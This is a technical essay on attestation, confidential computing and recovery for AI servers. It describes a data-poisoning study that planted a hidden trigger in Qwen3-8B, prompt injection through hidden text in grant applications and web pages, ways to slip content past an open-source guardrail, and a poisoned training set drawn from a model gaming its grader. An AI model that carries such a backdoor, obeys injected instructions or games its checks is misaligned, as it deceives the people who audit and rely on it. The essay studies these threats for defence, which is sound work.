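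Usama and Tiru (2026) presented an alternative that doesn't change the handshake. The client and server finish an ordinary handshake, then the client requests evidence, which the server ties to a secret from that connection. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the genuine server, each with a different secret, so evidence from one doesn't match the other. Usama is Muhammad Usama Sardar, so he isn't a neutral judge of the two designs, but the argument for this one seems sound.

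Its main weakness is that an application might send data as soon as the connection opens, before attestation has passed. Paul Wouters raised this problem at a meeting recorded in the IETF's *SEAT*. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that could prevent this by holding back outgoing traffic until attestation succeeds. It requires no changes to the application or its TLS library.

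### Side channels

A host can sometimes learn secrets from a protected VM without changing anything, so attestation still passes. Schlüter and colleagues cite two attacks on SEV-SNP, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, that recovered neural networks' weights and users' inputs. The attacker controlled the hypervisor and watched how encrypted memory changed. Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of AMD's newer processors, stops the hypervisor from reading the encrypted memory, but *TEE.fail* got around it by reading the memory bus. Weights that stay in a GPU's protected memory should be less exposed to attacks on the CPU's memory, although prompts still pass through the VM.

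### Who can accept the exclusion of physical attacks

Intel and AMD have a reasonable case for excluding physical attacks. Few attackers can reach a rack in a guarded data centre, and stronger memory encryption would reduce speed or capacity for every customer. But vendors also promote confidential computing as protection from the company that runs the server, which has physical access to the hardware. TCG's draft, by contrast, says supply chains are complex enough to assume that a motivated attacker will get physical access to a device at some point.

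The exclusion is acceptable for a company that runs its own model on its own premises. The company controls who enters the building and has strong reason to keep its own servers secure. It can also record each processor's identity on delivery and have the verifier reject evidence from any other processor, which stops an attacker from using a key extracted elsewhere.

It can also be acceptable at a large cloud provider, if customers mainly fear remote attacks by intruders and administrators. The customers then depend on the provider's guards and on its list of genuine chips. Participants in the IETF discussion asked how a customer would learn the chip identities on that list, and there seems to be no standard answer yet.

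The exclusion is not acceptable when the customer distrusts the operator. The company that licensed its private weights is in this position, because an operator could use $1,000 of equipment to steal a model worth far more. It should send the weights only to a site where it or a trusted third party controls physical access. The same applies to customers who send confidential prompts to small or anonymous hosts, whose buildings nobody has inspected.

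The table assumes that the verifier requires current firmware and ties the evidence to the connection.

| Attacker | What they can reach | What attestation is still worth |
|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | Software on the server, but usually not its signed firmware | A lot. It can reveal altered boot software and any other changed files that the server measures |
| Rogue administrator working remotely | The hypervisor, and perhaps the boot firmware | A fair amount, until someone finds the next flaw like Fabricked. Side channels may still leak data |
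| Cloud operator | All host software and firmware, and the building | Some protection against careless or curious staff, but little against a company determined to cheat |
| Someone with hands on the hardware | The memory bus and the wires to the TPM | Very little for the machine they can touch. A list of approved chips can stop them from using its keys to impersonate others |

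## What a valid attestation does not show about machine-learning software

Suppose nobody has tampered with the example server's hardware, and its evidence is true and describes the machine the customer is connected to. The customer then knows which firmware, packages and weights the server loaded, but not how the model will behave. The evidence also omits some of the text that steers the model.

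### A backdoor that matches its reference value

A hash only identifies a file of weights, so it will match its reference value even if poisoned training data has given the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input includes a particular trigger. Engineers can't reliably find a backdoor by reading billions of weights.

Checking training data can fail to reveal that it is poisoned. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found poisoned data that seems harmless until it is mixed with clean data. In their main experiment, they told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. Every request contained the name Michael. They kept only answers that were lists of whole numbers, so the 5,000 resulting examples contained no German words. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these examples never answered in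 German, even when a question mentioned Michael.

The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written, without the German instruction, in response to requests with other names or no name. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German for 72% of the questions that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. Training on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the change.

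Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on regression. In a stripped-down version, the model predicts the trait (here, speaking German) from two features, the number task and the trigger:

trait = a × task + b × trigger

Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the trigger, so any weights a on the task and b on the trigger fit the poisoned data if a + b = 1. Training also favours small adjustments, which in this setting puts most of the weight on the task. The trait therefore hardly appears when a later question contains the trigger but no number task. The clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the trait, so they push a towards 0 and therefore b towards 1. The trigger then produces the trait on any question.

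The effect also appeared with other models and other kinds of data:

| Poisoned data and the trait it produced | Trait rate with the trigger, poisoned data only | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists, German answers (Qwen3-8B) | 0% | 72.0% |
| Number lists, German answers (Gemma-3-4b) | 0% | 98.7% |
| Obsolete bird names, a 19th-century persona (Qwen3-8B) | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Transcripts of a model gaming its grader, misaligned answers (Qwen3-8B) | 6.7% | 15.7% |
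| Mislabelled digits with a white patch, wrong labels (small image classifier) | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The language models are small. In the German experiment, the effect required a trigger and a minimum number of poisoned examples. It was strongest when the clean data closely matched the poisoned data in task and format, so an attacker would have to supply such clean data too, or guess that the victim would.

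This example tests the Trusted Computing Group's claim that deviations caused by bad data "can be easily prevented". Suppose the publisher of the example server's model buys both datasets and checks their signatures, which are valid. A reviewer who reads the poisoned dataset finds only numbers, and one who trains a small test model on it finds nothing wrong. The publisher combines the datasets, tests the resulting model on questions that never mention Michael, and signs it, unaware that it contains a working backdoor.

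Signatures would still help the publisher exclude unknown suppliers and identify the source if somebody later discovered the backdoor. The Trusted Computing Group also recommends checking that the training provider has followed its standards. But a supplier can follow every standard on keys and firmware and still pass on poisoned data, so compliance does not show that the training data is safe.

### Text that works like code

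The claim is also doubtful for data that arrives while the model is running. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it processes as text, whereas a conventional program usually keeps them apart. A document can therefore contain instructions that the model follows, an attack known as prompt injection. The attack changes no files on the server, so the server's measurements stay the same.

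In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) considers a public agency that uses a language model to help score funding applications. An applicant could use white text or a PDF's metadata to hide an instruction to award the maximum score. Bicakci's proposed system hashes the original file, removes everything a human reader wouldn't see, and hashes the cleaned version. It also looks for suspicious phrases and records what it finds. A TEE then runs the model and signs a record that links both hashes to the model, the scoring rubric and the result.

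An applicant who appeals could use this record to show that the agency altered their application or used the wrong rubric. But if the filter misses a hidden instruction, the record will correctly certify that the approved model applied the approved rubric to a manipulative document. Bicakci claims only that attestation can show how the agency carried out an evaluation, not whether the evaluation was fair.

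Whether the operator can measure a piece of text in advance depends mostly on how often it changes. A system prompt, the text that a service puts before each conversation, may stay the same for weeks, so the operator can hash it like a configuration file. According to Bicakci, Microsoft's confidential inference service publishes a policy that lists the approved system prompts and models. An AI agent's skills can also go into the measured image if users can't add their own.

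Customers' prompts and retrieved web pages are new each time, so a verifier has no approved hashes to check them against. The server can still record their hashes for a later investigation. After the March attack on LiteLLM, Jim Fan of NVIDIA warned that any text file an agent reads could be used to attack it, and that a compromised agent could impersonate its user across all their accounts (The Decoder, *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware*, 2026).

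A confidential VM's launch measurement doesn't cover agents that an operator loads after launch, just as it doesn't cover containers that start late. Further measurement can record the agents' files, but it can't show how the agents will respond to the web pages they read.

### Proving what went into a model

Some researchers have tried to attest what a machine did as well as what it loaded. In property attestation, a TEE carries out an operation such as training or testing a model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a report that links them. A verifier can then confirm that a set of weights came from a particular training program and dataset.

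*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of TEEs for this purpose to Laminator (2024), which some of the same researchers helped design. Laminator worked with classifiers and ran all computation in a CPU enclave. That isn't practical for a large language model, which needs a GPU and often a dataset too big for protected memory.

The dataset then has to stay on a disk that the host controls. If the program hashed the whole dataset before training, the host could change a record afterwards. The program could instead hash each record as it reads it, but training usually reads records in random order, and the result of an ordinary running hash depends on the order.

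Chantasantitam and colleagues solve this with a multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order. The program hashes each record together with its position in the dataset, then multiplies the hashes and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime number. As a toy version, take the prime 101 and three records, A, B and C, whose hashes are 3, 5 and 7:

| What the program reads | Hashes | Product | Remainder |
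|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3, 5, 7 | 105 | 4 |
| C, A, B, in the random order it asked for | 7, 3, 5 | 105 | 4 |
| A, B and an altered C | 3, 5, 8 | 120 | 19 |
| A, then C when it asked for B, then B when it asked for C | 3, 6, 11 | 198 | 97 |

The last row shows why each record's position matters. The host has returned genuine records in the wrong places, which could bias training, but C hashed with B's position gives 6 instead of 7. The real system uses SHA-256 and a 2,048-bit prime. It works only if the program reads every record exactly once. Because dataset publishers usually provide ordinary hashes, the system can also sign a statement that an ordinary hash and a multiset hash belong to the same dataset.

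The prototype ran in a TDX confidential VM with an H100 GPU, and its reports included the GPU's own evidence. Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of under 11% for common operations, but two of their results are slightly higher. They also calculate overhead as a share of the total time, which makes large overheads look smaller. The table instead compares each job's time with and without measurement on the same protected machine. Any dataset a job used was on disk.

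| Job | Without measurement | With measurement | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B | 361.8 min | 369.6 min | 2% |
| Quantising Llama-3.1-8B | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 5% |
| Training GPT-2 | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 6% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| A 50-prompt session with Llama-3.1-8B | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 13% |
| Preprocessing 1% of a book dataset | 236.1 s | 378.6 s | 60% |
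| Computing statistics on the whole book dataset | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 74% |
| One prompt to Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

Measuring a record takes about 2.5 milliseconds whatever the job, so the delay is most noticeable when each record needs little processing. The single prompt takes three times as long mainly because the system hashes all 15 gigabytes of weights for it. A busy server could presumably hash the weights once and keep them in protected memory.

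The researchers used a formal verification tool to check that a dishonest host can't forge a report. Their analysis excludes side channels, physical attacks and denial of service. They also leave training across many machines to future work, although that is how developers train the largest models. They trained only one model from scratch, GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

Such a report would help somewhat against the backdoor in the German experiment, because it would name both datasets and an auditor would know to test them together. But the auditor would still have to think to include the name Michael, and the report would be equally valid if the training data were harmless.

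### Proving a test result

Model providers often don't want to give their weights to an auditor, and auditors don't want to reveal test questions that the provider could train on. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose letting a TEE hold both:

1. If the model is too large for the TEE, the provider first has a TEE quantise it. The TEE signs a statement that links the smaller copy's hash to the original's.
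2. The provider and the auditor check the TEE's evidence, then send it the encrypted weights and the encrypted tests. The TEE runs the tests in a sandbox and publishes the score in a transparency log, with the hashes of the model and the tests.
3. When a customer later sends a prompt, another TEE checks that it has loaded a model with the right hash. It then signs a record that links the answer to the model and its score.

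The customer can therefore confirm that the provider hasn't swapped the audited model for another. The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU.

Schnabl and colleagues report that the TEE costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but their own prices suggest a ratio of about 48, with the TEE at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU at $0.12. The 21.7 figure matches the ratio for an ordinary CPU without a TEE, which costs $2.61. The researchers expect a version with confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times, and later tests of those GPUs suggest it may be lower still.

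The quantised 4-bit model answered 51.4% of the MMLU questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision version on the GPU. A provider that audits the quantised copy but deploys the original is asking customers to accept the copy's score as an approximation.

The score is only as informative as the tests. A German-speaking backdoor would not show up in a test that leaves out its trigger, and attestation would make the misleadingly good result look more authoritative. Providers might also run a test or a prompt many times and publish only the best outcome with a valid signature. To limit this for individual prompts, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that verifiers issue challenge numbers that soon expire, or ask for evidence covering a whole session.

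### Proving that a filter ran

People who use someone else's AI agent usually have only the developer's word that it has a guardrail, a filter that checks requests, actions or answers. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation to provide better evidence. A TEE measures an open-source program that contains the guardrail, then loads the developer's private agent into that program. All the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the program. The TEE signs a statement containing the program's measurement and a hash of the request and the answer.

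To test the verifier, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a random byte of the signed statement 100 times and the agent's answer 100 times. The verifier detected every change. Hashes and signatures should detect such changes, so the tests mainly show that the researchers implemented the system correctly. Running in the TEE made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and signing added about a tenth of a second.

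The guardrail itself was much less reliable. Jin and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on a public set of examples. It caught 54% of the unsafe ones (its recall), and 59% of its warnings were correct (its precision). F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) = 0.56

The guardrail would therefore miss nearly half of such unsafe content, and every missed answer would come with a valid proof that the guardrail had run. A dishonest developer could get even more past it, because anyone can study an open-source guardrail and search for wording it fails to catch.

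Two other weaknesses come from what the TEE doesn't measure. If the agent can run commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents that consist of prompts. In their experiment, Llama Guard ran on an outside company's servers. Users can tell from the measured program where it sent the text, but they have to trust that company to run the right model. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

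### The October LiteLLM release, check by check

Ordinary packages can also pass attestation while doing harm. Suppose the operator of the example server used LiteLLM as a gateway when the malicious version 1.107.0 appeared in October. Whether the server's checks caught that version would depend on where the operator got the reference values.

The signature on the malicious container image in October would probably have passed verification, because the image did come from LiteLLM. After the March attack, Dholakia explained in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that signing would let users verify for themselves that images came from LiteLLM.

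Looking for a matching release on GitHub would have exposed the malicious versions in March, when The Decoder reported that they had none. The same check would have failed in October, because GitHub had a source tag for 1.107.0 that contained no malware.

Pip's hash check would have blocked the release if the operator had pinned an earlier, reviewed version. But if the operator's build system had fetched the newest version at noon on 21 October and written its hash into the requirements file, the hash would have matched and pip would have installed the malware on every server.

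With a custom IMA policy for Python files, file measurement would have logged the change, including the startup files (`cook.pth` and `sitecustomize.py`, according to IT-Administrator). The built-in policy could have missed both files, but it would probably have recorded the compiled part of the malware when it ran.

The TPM would have signed the log in either case, and the verifier's decision would again have depended on its reference values:

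| Check | Reference values from a reviewed earlier version | Reference values from the new release |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the container image | Passes | Passes |
| Pip's hash check | Refuses to install 1.107.0 | Installs it |
| File measurement with a custom policy | Records files that aren't on the approved list | Records files that all match the list |
| Attestation | Fails, and the key service can withhold the weights | Passes |

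The attacker must not be able to alter the review. LiteLLM says that after the March attack, its team checked its last 20 versions for signs of compromise and the security firm Veria Labs reviewed them separately. Hashes of those versions would have been much better reference values than hashes from the release pipeline. LiteLLM had hired Veria Labs, so the review wasn't independent of the company, but someone who stole LiteLLM's GitHub tokens couldn't have changed the findings.

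The reviewers also have to examine the package that people install, since the malware wasn't in the source on GitHub. Alternatively, a third party could have built version 1.107.0 from that source and compared the result with the published package. The two would have differed because the attacker's build used a lookalike repository. This comparison works only if honest builders get identical files from the same source, because harmless differences would otherwise hide the malicious one.

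### Whether audits can keep up with weekly releases

Supporters of attestation can reply that they never meant a hash to be trusted without review. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a hash gains meaning from an audit or from public scrutiny. On this view, attestation wasn't at fault in the cases of the LiteLLM release and the backdoored model, because nobody had reviewed the reference values. The reply is reasonable, but it means relying mostly on reviewers to find malicious code.

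The Trusted Computing Group accepts that nobody can audit every piece of software, but its proposal for shared audits would solve the cost problem. A server that uses 200 packages, each with one release a month, gets about 46 releases a week. If each release takes a day to review, that is work for nine full-time reviewers. Few operators would pay for nine reviewers on their own, but a thousand could easily split the cost.

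Sharing doesn't make an audit faster, though. LiteLLM published 24 numbered releases in the roughly 29 weeks after its first release following the March attack. At that rate, a newer version would usually come out before a two-week audit finished.

Waiting to install a release is dangerous when it fixes a security flaw. LiteLLM says attackers can now use AI agents to work out how to exploit a flaw from the published fix. It therefore plans to give fixes for the most severe flaws to organisations through a private registry before publishing them. This may protect those organisations, but they would install the most urgent changes before the public could inspect them.

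Public scrutiny takes less organisation than an audit and seems to work quickly against crude attacks. PyPI quarantined the malicious versions after about 40 minutes in March and under two hours in October. Willison, a software developer and blogger, notes that pip 26.1 added lockfiles, which record exact versions, and a "cooldown", which lets operators automatically wait before accepting a new release.

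A cooldown still depends on somebody finding the malware while everyone else waits. People discovered the March attack because the package crashed inside a code editor. Better-written malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer, until after a cooldown had expired.

Operators can also reduce the number of packages that need review. Fan recommends small, purpose-built programs instead of long chains of dependencies. When attackers published a malicious version of the AI company Mistral's Python package in May, LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using that package.

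On the example server, the firmware and kernel change slowly enough for audits to be realistic. For most Python packages, the operator will have to rely on a short wait and automated scanning, and review changes only in the few packages that handle passwords or customers' data. Model weights change less often than packages, so the operator has time to test them, but a test finds a backdoor only if it happens to include the trigger.

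## How to restore an AI system after tampering

Reviews and tests will miss some malicious code, so the operator also needs a way to return the example server to an approved state. The operator can't rely on damaged software to repair itself, because an attacker may control the repair too. NIST's SP 800-193 addresses this problem for firmware.

### What NIST requires for firmware

In the draft guidelines, Regenscheid bases recovery on a root of trust for recovery, which must be able to obtain and install an authentic copy of the firmware. An attack that corrupts the running firmware must not make recovery impossible. The server's baseboard management controller (BMC) could meet this requirement by keeping its recovery code and a spare firmware image in flash memory that the running firmware can't write to. Only a signed update could replace the spare.

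Recovery from a local image is usually quickest and works without a network, but many devices have no room for a second image. These devices can download one instead, provided they check its signature before installing it. Regenscheid recommends supporting both methods. A local image may be years old and have known flaws, so the device can first start from it and then install a recent one. The operator should keep the device off the public network until the recent image is installed.

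Automatic recovery is faster when an attack hits thousands of machines at once. But it may reinstall the version the attacker exploited, so the attacker breaks in again and the device recovers again, which Regenscheid calls an attack/recovery cycle. Automatic recovery may also overwrite the evidence. Manual recovery gives an administrator time to copy the damaged image and choose a safe version, which seems better for a single compromised server.

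Settings are harder to restore than code because they differ from owner to owner, so the manufacturer can't sign the correct ones. Regenscheid requires devices to support backups of their settings, and lets a device treat settings as good if it has restarted successfully with them. That is a weak security test, since a setting that opens a debugging interface won't stop the device from starting, so devices must also be able to return to factory defaults. A device must not follow a recovery policy stored among the settings it is recovering, because the attacker may have changed the policy too. Regenscheid suggests a fixed order instead, such as trying the last good settings first, then an earlier saved copy, then a copy on the company's storage, and finally the factory defaults.

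The administrator should restore Secure Boot's keys first, starting with the platform key, and then its lists of allowed and forbidden programs. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *CSI UEFI Secure Boot*, the platform key authorises changes to a set of key exchange keys, and those keys authorise changes to the lists. If an intruder has added their own key exchange key, deleting a malicious entry from the allowed list achieves little, because they can sign an update that adds another. The factory copy of the forbidden list may predate the revocation of the forgotten shims, so the administrator should then install the latest version.

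NIST's requirements cover only firmware and its settings, so a server can meet all of them and still run a malicious Python package from its disk.

### How CyRes returns control to the recovery code

Recovery code is useless if malware can keep it from running. The Trusted Computing Group's *Ensuring cyber resilience from the hardware up* (2025) describes the group's Cyber Resilient Technologies (CyRes) design, which addresses this problem with three parts. The resilience target is the code or function that needs protection. The resilience engine repairs and updates the target. The resilience authority, which is outside the device, sets the engine's policy. On a network card, the target might be the main firmware, the engine a small program that starts before that firmware, and the authority a management server run by the operator.

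The design also needs latches and a watchdog. *The Lazarus Effect* (Huber, Hristozov and colleagues, 2020) defines a latch as either open or locked. Software can lock it, but only a reset can open it again. A write latch protects code from changes, and a read-write latch also hides secrets. A watchdog is a timer that resets the device when it runs out.

Together they work like this:

1. After a reset, the latches are open and the engine runs first, with full access to storage.
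2. The engine checks the target and, if necessary, repairs or updates it. Stremlau's diagram of the design shows another reset after such work.
3. The engine locks the latches over its own code and starts the watchdog.
4. The target runs. Even malware with full control of the target can't change the engine, because the latches stay locked.
5. If the watchdog runs out, it resets the device and the engine takes over again.

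Malware could try to restart the device to open the latches, but the engine would then run before the malware did.

An ordinary watchdog would not be enough. It relies on the running software to send a regular signal that it hasn't crashed, and malware can send that signal too. In CyRes, the authority manages the watchdog from outside. *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (Xu, Huber and colleagues) shows one way to do this in a research system called CIDER. CIDER isn't the TCG specification, but Rob Spiger, a chair of the CyRes work group, helped design it.

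In CIDER, the device's firmware gets a nonce from the watchdog and sends it to the owner's server along with attestation evidence. If the server accepts the evidence, it returns a signed ticket containing the nonce and a number of seconds. The watchdog checks the signature and postpones the reset by that number of seconds. Suppose a device has 20 hours left when its owner discovers malware on it. The owner stops issuing tickets, and the device resets within 20 hours whatever the malware does. A shorter time limit removes malware sooner, but it also means a network failure causes a reset sooner.

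Malware might instead try to make the device unusable. Huber and colleagues list several methods, including constantly writing to flash memory to wear it out, entering a low-power state in which the watchdog stops, and switching off the network hardware that the device needs to download a clean image. In their system, Lazarus, code in a TEE controls access to these components. Lazarus also implements the latches and the watchdog in the TEE, so cheap chips don't need extra hardware.

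Neither system guarantees recovery. *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* (2024) found that attackers could make devices unavailable by manipulating the tickets, and could prevent recovery by exploiting a weakness in the trusted firmware. Its redesign adds a minimal mode that keeps a device's basic functions running during an attack. Under network attack, this raised availability from 1.66% with Lazarus to 99.95%, although the second figure counts time in the minimal mode as uptime. The reset is therefore protected from malware only if the watchdog and the engine have no flaw that the malware can exploit.

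### Why the first version fits AI servers poorly

Version 1 of the CyRes specification was still the latest in late 2026. It was written with small connected devices in mind, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *Developing Cyber Resilient Devices in the Wake of Growing Attacks* (2023). Its engine works around the time the device boots. A smart thermostat can restart every night without anyone noticing, but the example server may run for a month, during which the engine neither inspects nor repairs anything.

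More frequent resets would shorten the gap, but each one interrupts customers' requests and empties the GPUs' memory, so the server has to load the weights and pass attestation again. If this takes ten minutes a day, one server loses only 0.7% of its time. But a training job that needs 1,000 servers at once would hardly make progress if each server reset daily at its own time, because one of them would reset every 86 seconds on average. The operator would have to save the job's state and then reset all the servers together.

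The Trusted Computing Group plans to support persistent engines, which stay active after boot, in the second version. Such an engine could presumably check and repair a server's components without waiting for a restart. But it would run at the same time as the malware, so the second version will need a convincing way to protect it. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by running CIDER only at boot, because isolating trusted code from hostile code on the same machine takes complex hardware, which has had serious bugs and side channels.

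A separate processor is one possible solution, and servers already have one in the BMC. Xu and colleagues note that data-centre administrators can use such processors to reinstall software regardless of the main system's state. The BMC then needs its own means of recovery, as do the GPUs and network cards. TCG allows several resilient modules in one platform. The CHIPS Alliance, an industry group that develops open chip designs, is working on a root of trust for data-centre processors, GPUs, network cards and disks that includes recovery as well as identity and measurement.

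### Restoring the example server, step by step

Suppose the example server has run the malicious LiteLLM release for several hours. Nobody yet knows whether the malware gained administrator rights. The operator could proceed as follows:

1. **Isolate the server.** An administrator blocks its traffic at the network switch, since malware could undo a block set on the server itself. The key service stops releasing keys to the server, and the operator starts revoking every password and token it could read, using a different machine. The server stays on.
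2. **Preserve the evidence.** Investigators copy the memory, disks, event logs and BMC logs, and record a hash of each copy. The host can't read a confidential VM's memory, so the operator needs a collection tool inside the VM, prepared in advance.
3. **Reset everything.** The administrator disconnects the power, because the BMC keeps running when the server is merely switched off. Xu and colleagues require any device that can write to main memory or reset the processor to restart with it. Otherwise, a compromised card could interfere with the clean software as it starts.
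4. **Restore the firmware, then the system image.** The BMC comes first, followed by the boot firmware, its settings and the cards. The administrator then erases the disks and installs a new image, built on a machine that never ran the package.
5. **Update the reference values.** The operator removes the malicious files' hashes from the verifier's approved list and adds those of the new image.
6. **Attest again.** The verifier sends a fresh nonce and checks the restored server against the new list.
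7. **Release new keys.** The server receives new credentials and a new private key for its connections to customers. The operator seals the new disk key to the new measurements. The TPM's attestation key can stay, because malware can ask a TPM to use that key but can't copy it.
8. **Return to service.** The server first answers test questions, then takes a small share of customers' requests while administrators watch its network traffic.

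eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposes Credentials Across AI Ecosystems* also recommends rebuilding affected systems rather than cleaning them in place. An administrator who cleans a system has to find every background service and container that the malware created, whereas a rebuild removes even those that nobody found. The search is still worth making on the copied disks and on other machines, since the malware may have spread.

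The operator needs a pre-attack version of the package for the new image. After the March compromise, LiteLLM published SHA-256 hashes of the releases it had audited, so users could identify a clean version within three days. Without such a list, the operator can use a version whose hash they recorded before the attacker had access to the publisher.

Several shortcuts would undo part of the work:

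| Mistake in the order | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Copying evidence before isolating the server | The malware goes on sending out data during the copying, which may take hours |
| Resetting before copying memory | Code that existed only in memory disappears, along with clues about which secrets it read |
| Installing the image before the firmware | Malicious firmware can alter the new operating system |
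| Attesting before updating the reference values | The clean image fails, or a server that still contains the malware passes |
| Releasing new keys before attesting | Any malware that survived can steal them |
| Returning to service before revoking the old credentials | The attacker can log in again with a stolen password |

Rewriting all the firmware may be excessive if the package ran under an unprivileged account and had no route to the BMC. The boot measurements help somewhat with this decision, but they may not cover the BMC or every card. On a server that holds a private model, overlooking malicious firmware seems much worse than spending an extra hour on the work.

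### Secrets, models and memory

According to TCG's article on AI, CyRes offers reliable recovery "to a known, good state even if the platform has been compromised". This is a reasonable aim for firmware, which has a signed original, but it is much harder to achieve for the parts of an AI system that change through use.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training, usually with the other data needed to resume training. A retrieval index is a searchable collection of documents from which software picks passages to add to a model's prompt. An agent's memory consists of notes the agent saves in one session and reads in later ones.

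| What the attacker affected | Is restoring a copy enough? | How to find the last clean copy |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords, tokens and private keys | No. The operator has to revoke and replace them | No copy is safe. List every secret the server could read after the malware first ran |
| A published model's weights | Yes, if the attacker only altered them | Compare the files with the publisher's signed hashes |
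| Training checkpoints | Yes, but the operator has to repeat all later training | Take the last one saved before the intruder had access, and check it against a hash kept elsewhere |
| A model fine-tuned on poisoned data | Only if the copy predates the poisoned data | Trace when training first used anything from that source |
| A retrieval index | Usually, after adding newer documents again | Check the records of when each document arrived and who added it |
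| An agent's memory | Only if the copy predates the malicious text | Find when the agent first read that text |

Restoring a file of stolen credentials gives the server back secrets that the thief also has, so the operator has to revoke them. eSecurity Planet advises ending active sessions too, since an attacker who is already logged in may stay logged in after a password change. If the thief took a signing key, everything signed with it since the theft is suspect. As with credentials, restoring private weights does not take back a stolen copy.

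When choosing a checkpoint to restore, the date of the intrusion matters more than the date of discovery. Suppose a training job saves a checkpoint at the end of each day, an intruder gains access on day 12 and the operator notices at the end of day 20. The last checkpoint that is certainly clean comes from day 11, so nine days of training are in doubt. The later checkpoints may be fine, but each builds on the one before, so altering one affects all that follow. If the training is exactly repeatable, the operator can rerun day 12 and compare the new checkpoint's hash with that of the saved one. Large training jobs often aren't, because small differences in the order of calculations change how numbers round.

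Poisoned training data may have arrived months before anyone trained on it, and every checkpoint since then can have a correct hash. The operator has to restore a model from before the data was first used, remove the data and retrain. It's safest to remove everything from the suspect source, because the poisoned number lists in Clarke and colleagues' experiment looked harmless individually. Further training on clean data isn't a reliable cure, because in that experiment it made the backdoor appear.

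An operator can rebuild a retrieval index from the original documents and leave out any from an untrusted source. This takes longer than restoring a backup, but it keeps legitimate documents that arrived after the attack. It works only if the operator kept the originals and a record of where each came from.

Restoring an agent's memory can restart an attack even when the rest of the system is clean. Suppose an agent installed a package because of an instruction on a malicious web page, then saved the instruction as a useful tip. The operator rebuilds the server and restores yesterday's memory, and the server passes attestation. The agent then reads the tip and installs the package again. This is the attack/recovery cycle that Regenscheid describes, with the saved tip in place of vulnerable firmware. Deleting the tip may not be enough if the agent has since written other notes based on it.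 If each note records its source, the operator can remove everything that derives from the malicious page. Otherwise, it seems safest to start with an empty memory and let people add back the notes they need.

### Recovering from a flaw in the attestation platform

A flaw like Fabricked requires a different kind of recovery, because a server's evidence may have been false even though every file on it looked correct. Stored evidence can help identify which servers ran the vulnerable firmware and when, but not whether anyone exploited the flaw, because a successful attack would also have left valid evidence.

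The operator must first decide whether to keep using the affected servers until a patch arrives. For an ordinary service, continuing may be reasonable with tighter control over who can administer the hosts. The company that licensed its private weights should withhold its key, because it distrusts the people who could exploit the flaw.

Once a patch exists, the operator rolls it out gradually, like any other update, and then raises the verifier's minimum version. Raising it before the rollout makes every unpatched server fail verification at once. That may be right for the most sensitive models, but it stops the service for users of all the others.

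The verifier must also reject certificates for signing keys that an attacker may have obtained. On AMD's processors, the higher minimum version already excludes the old keys. For DICE devices, Stremlau presents the change of keys as an advantage because patching a vulnerable layer automatically replaces the secret it leaked.

Whether the replacement shuts the thief out depends on which secret leaked. In the toy example of DICE, the loader's secret was 679 and the main firmware's was 871. Suppose a patch changes the main firmware's measurement from 118 to 120:

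new firmware secret: 7 × 679 + 120 = 4,873, which gives 873

On a real device, a thief who has only the old firmware secret can't calculate the new one. But a thief who has the loader's secret, 679, can, because the patch's measurement is public, so the manufacturer has to patch the loader as well. If that changes the loader's measurement from 305 to 306, its secret becomes 680 and the firmware's becomes 880, and the thief can't calculate either from 679. If the device's original secret leaked, no patch helps, because the thief can calculate every later secret from it.

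New keys also make it harder to recognise the device. Huber and colleagues point out that the owner's server can't predict a device's identity after its recovery code is updated, so it can't verify that the device installed the update. Their extension, DICE++, lets the device prove that it installed a particular update and keep the same identity. Without a similar extension, the manufacturer or operator has to certify the new key under conditions they trust, for instance with a technician at the machine.

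The key service should issue fresh keys for the weights, the disks and the connections to customers only after this is done. The operator should re-encrypt the stored weights under the new key and destroy the old copies. Customers whose prompts passed through the vulnerable servers need to know the dates so they can change any passwords in those prompts.

Some flaws can't be patched. If someone extracts a processor's attestation key by tapping its memory bus, as in the *TEE.fail* attack, new firmware may give the processor a new key, but the same equipment can extract that one too. The manufacturer can revoke the key's certificate, and the verifier can remove the processor from its list of approved chips. The operator then has to replace the processor and find out who had access to the building.
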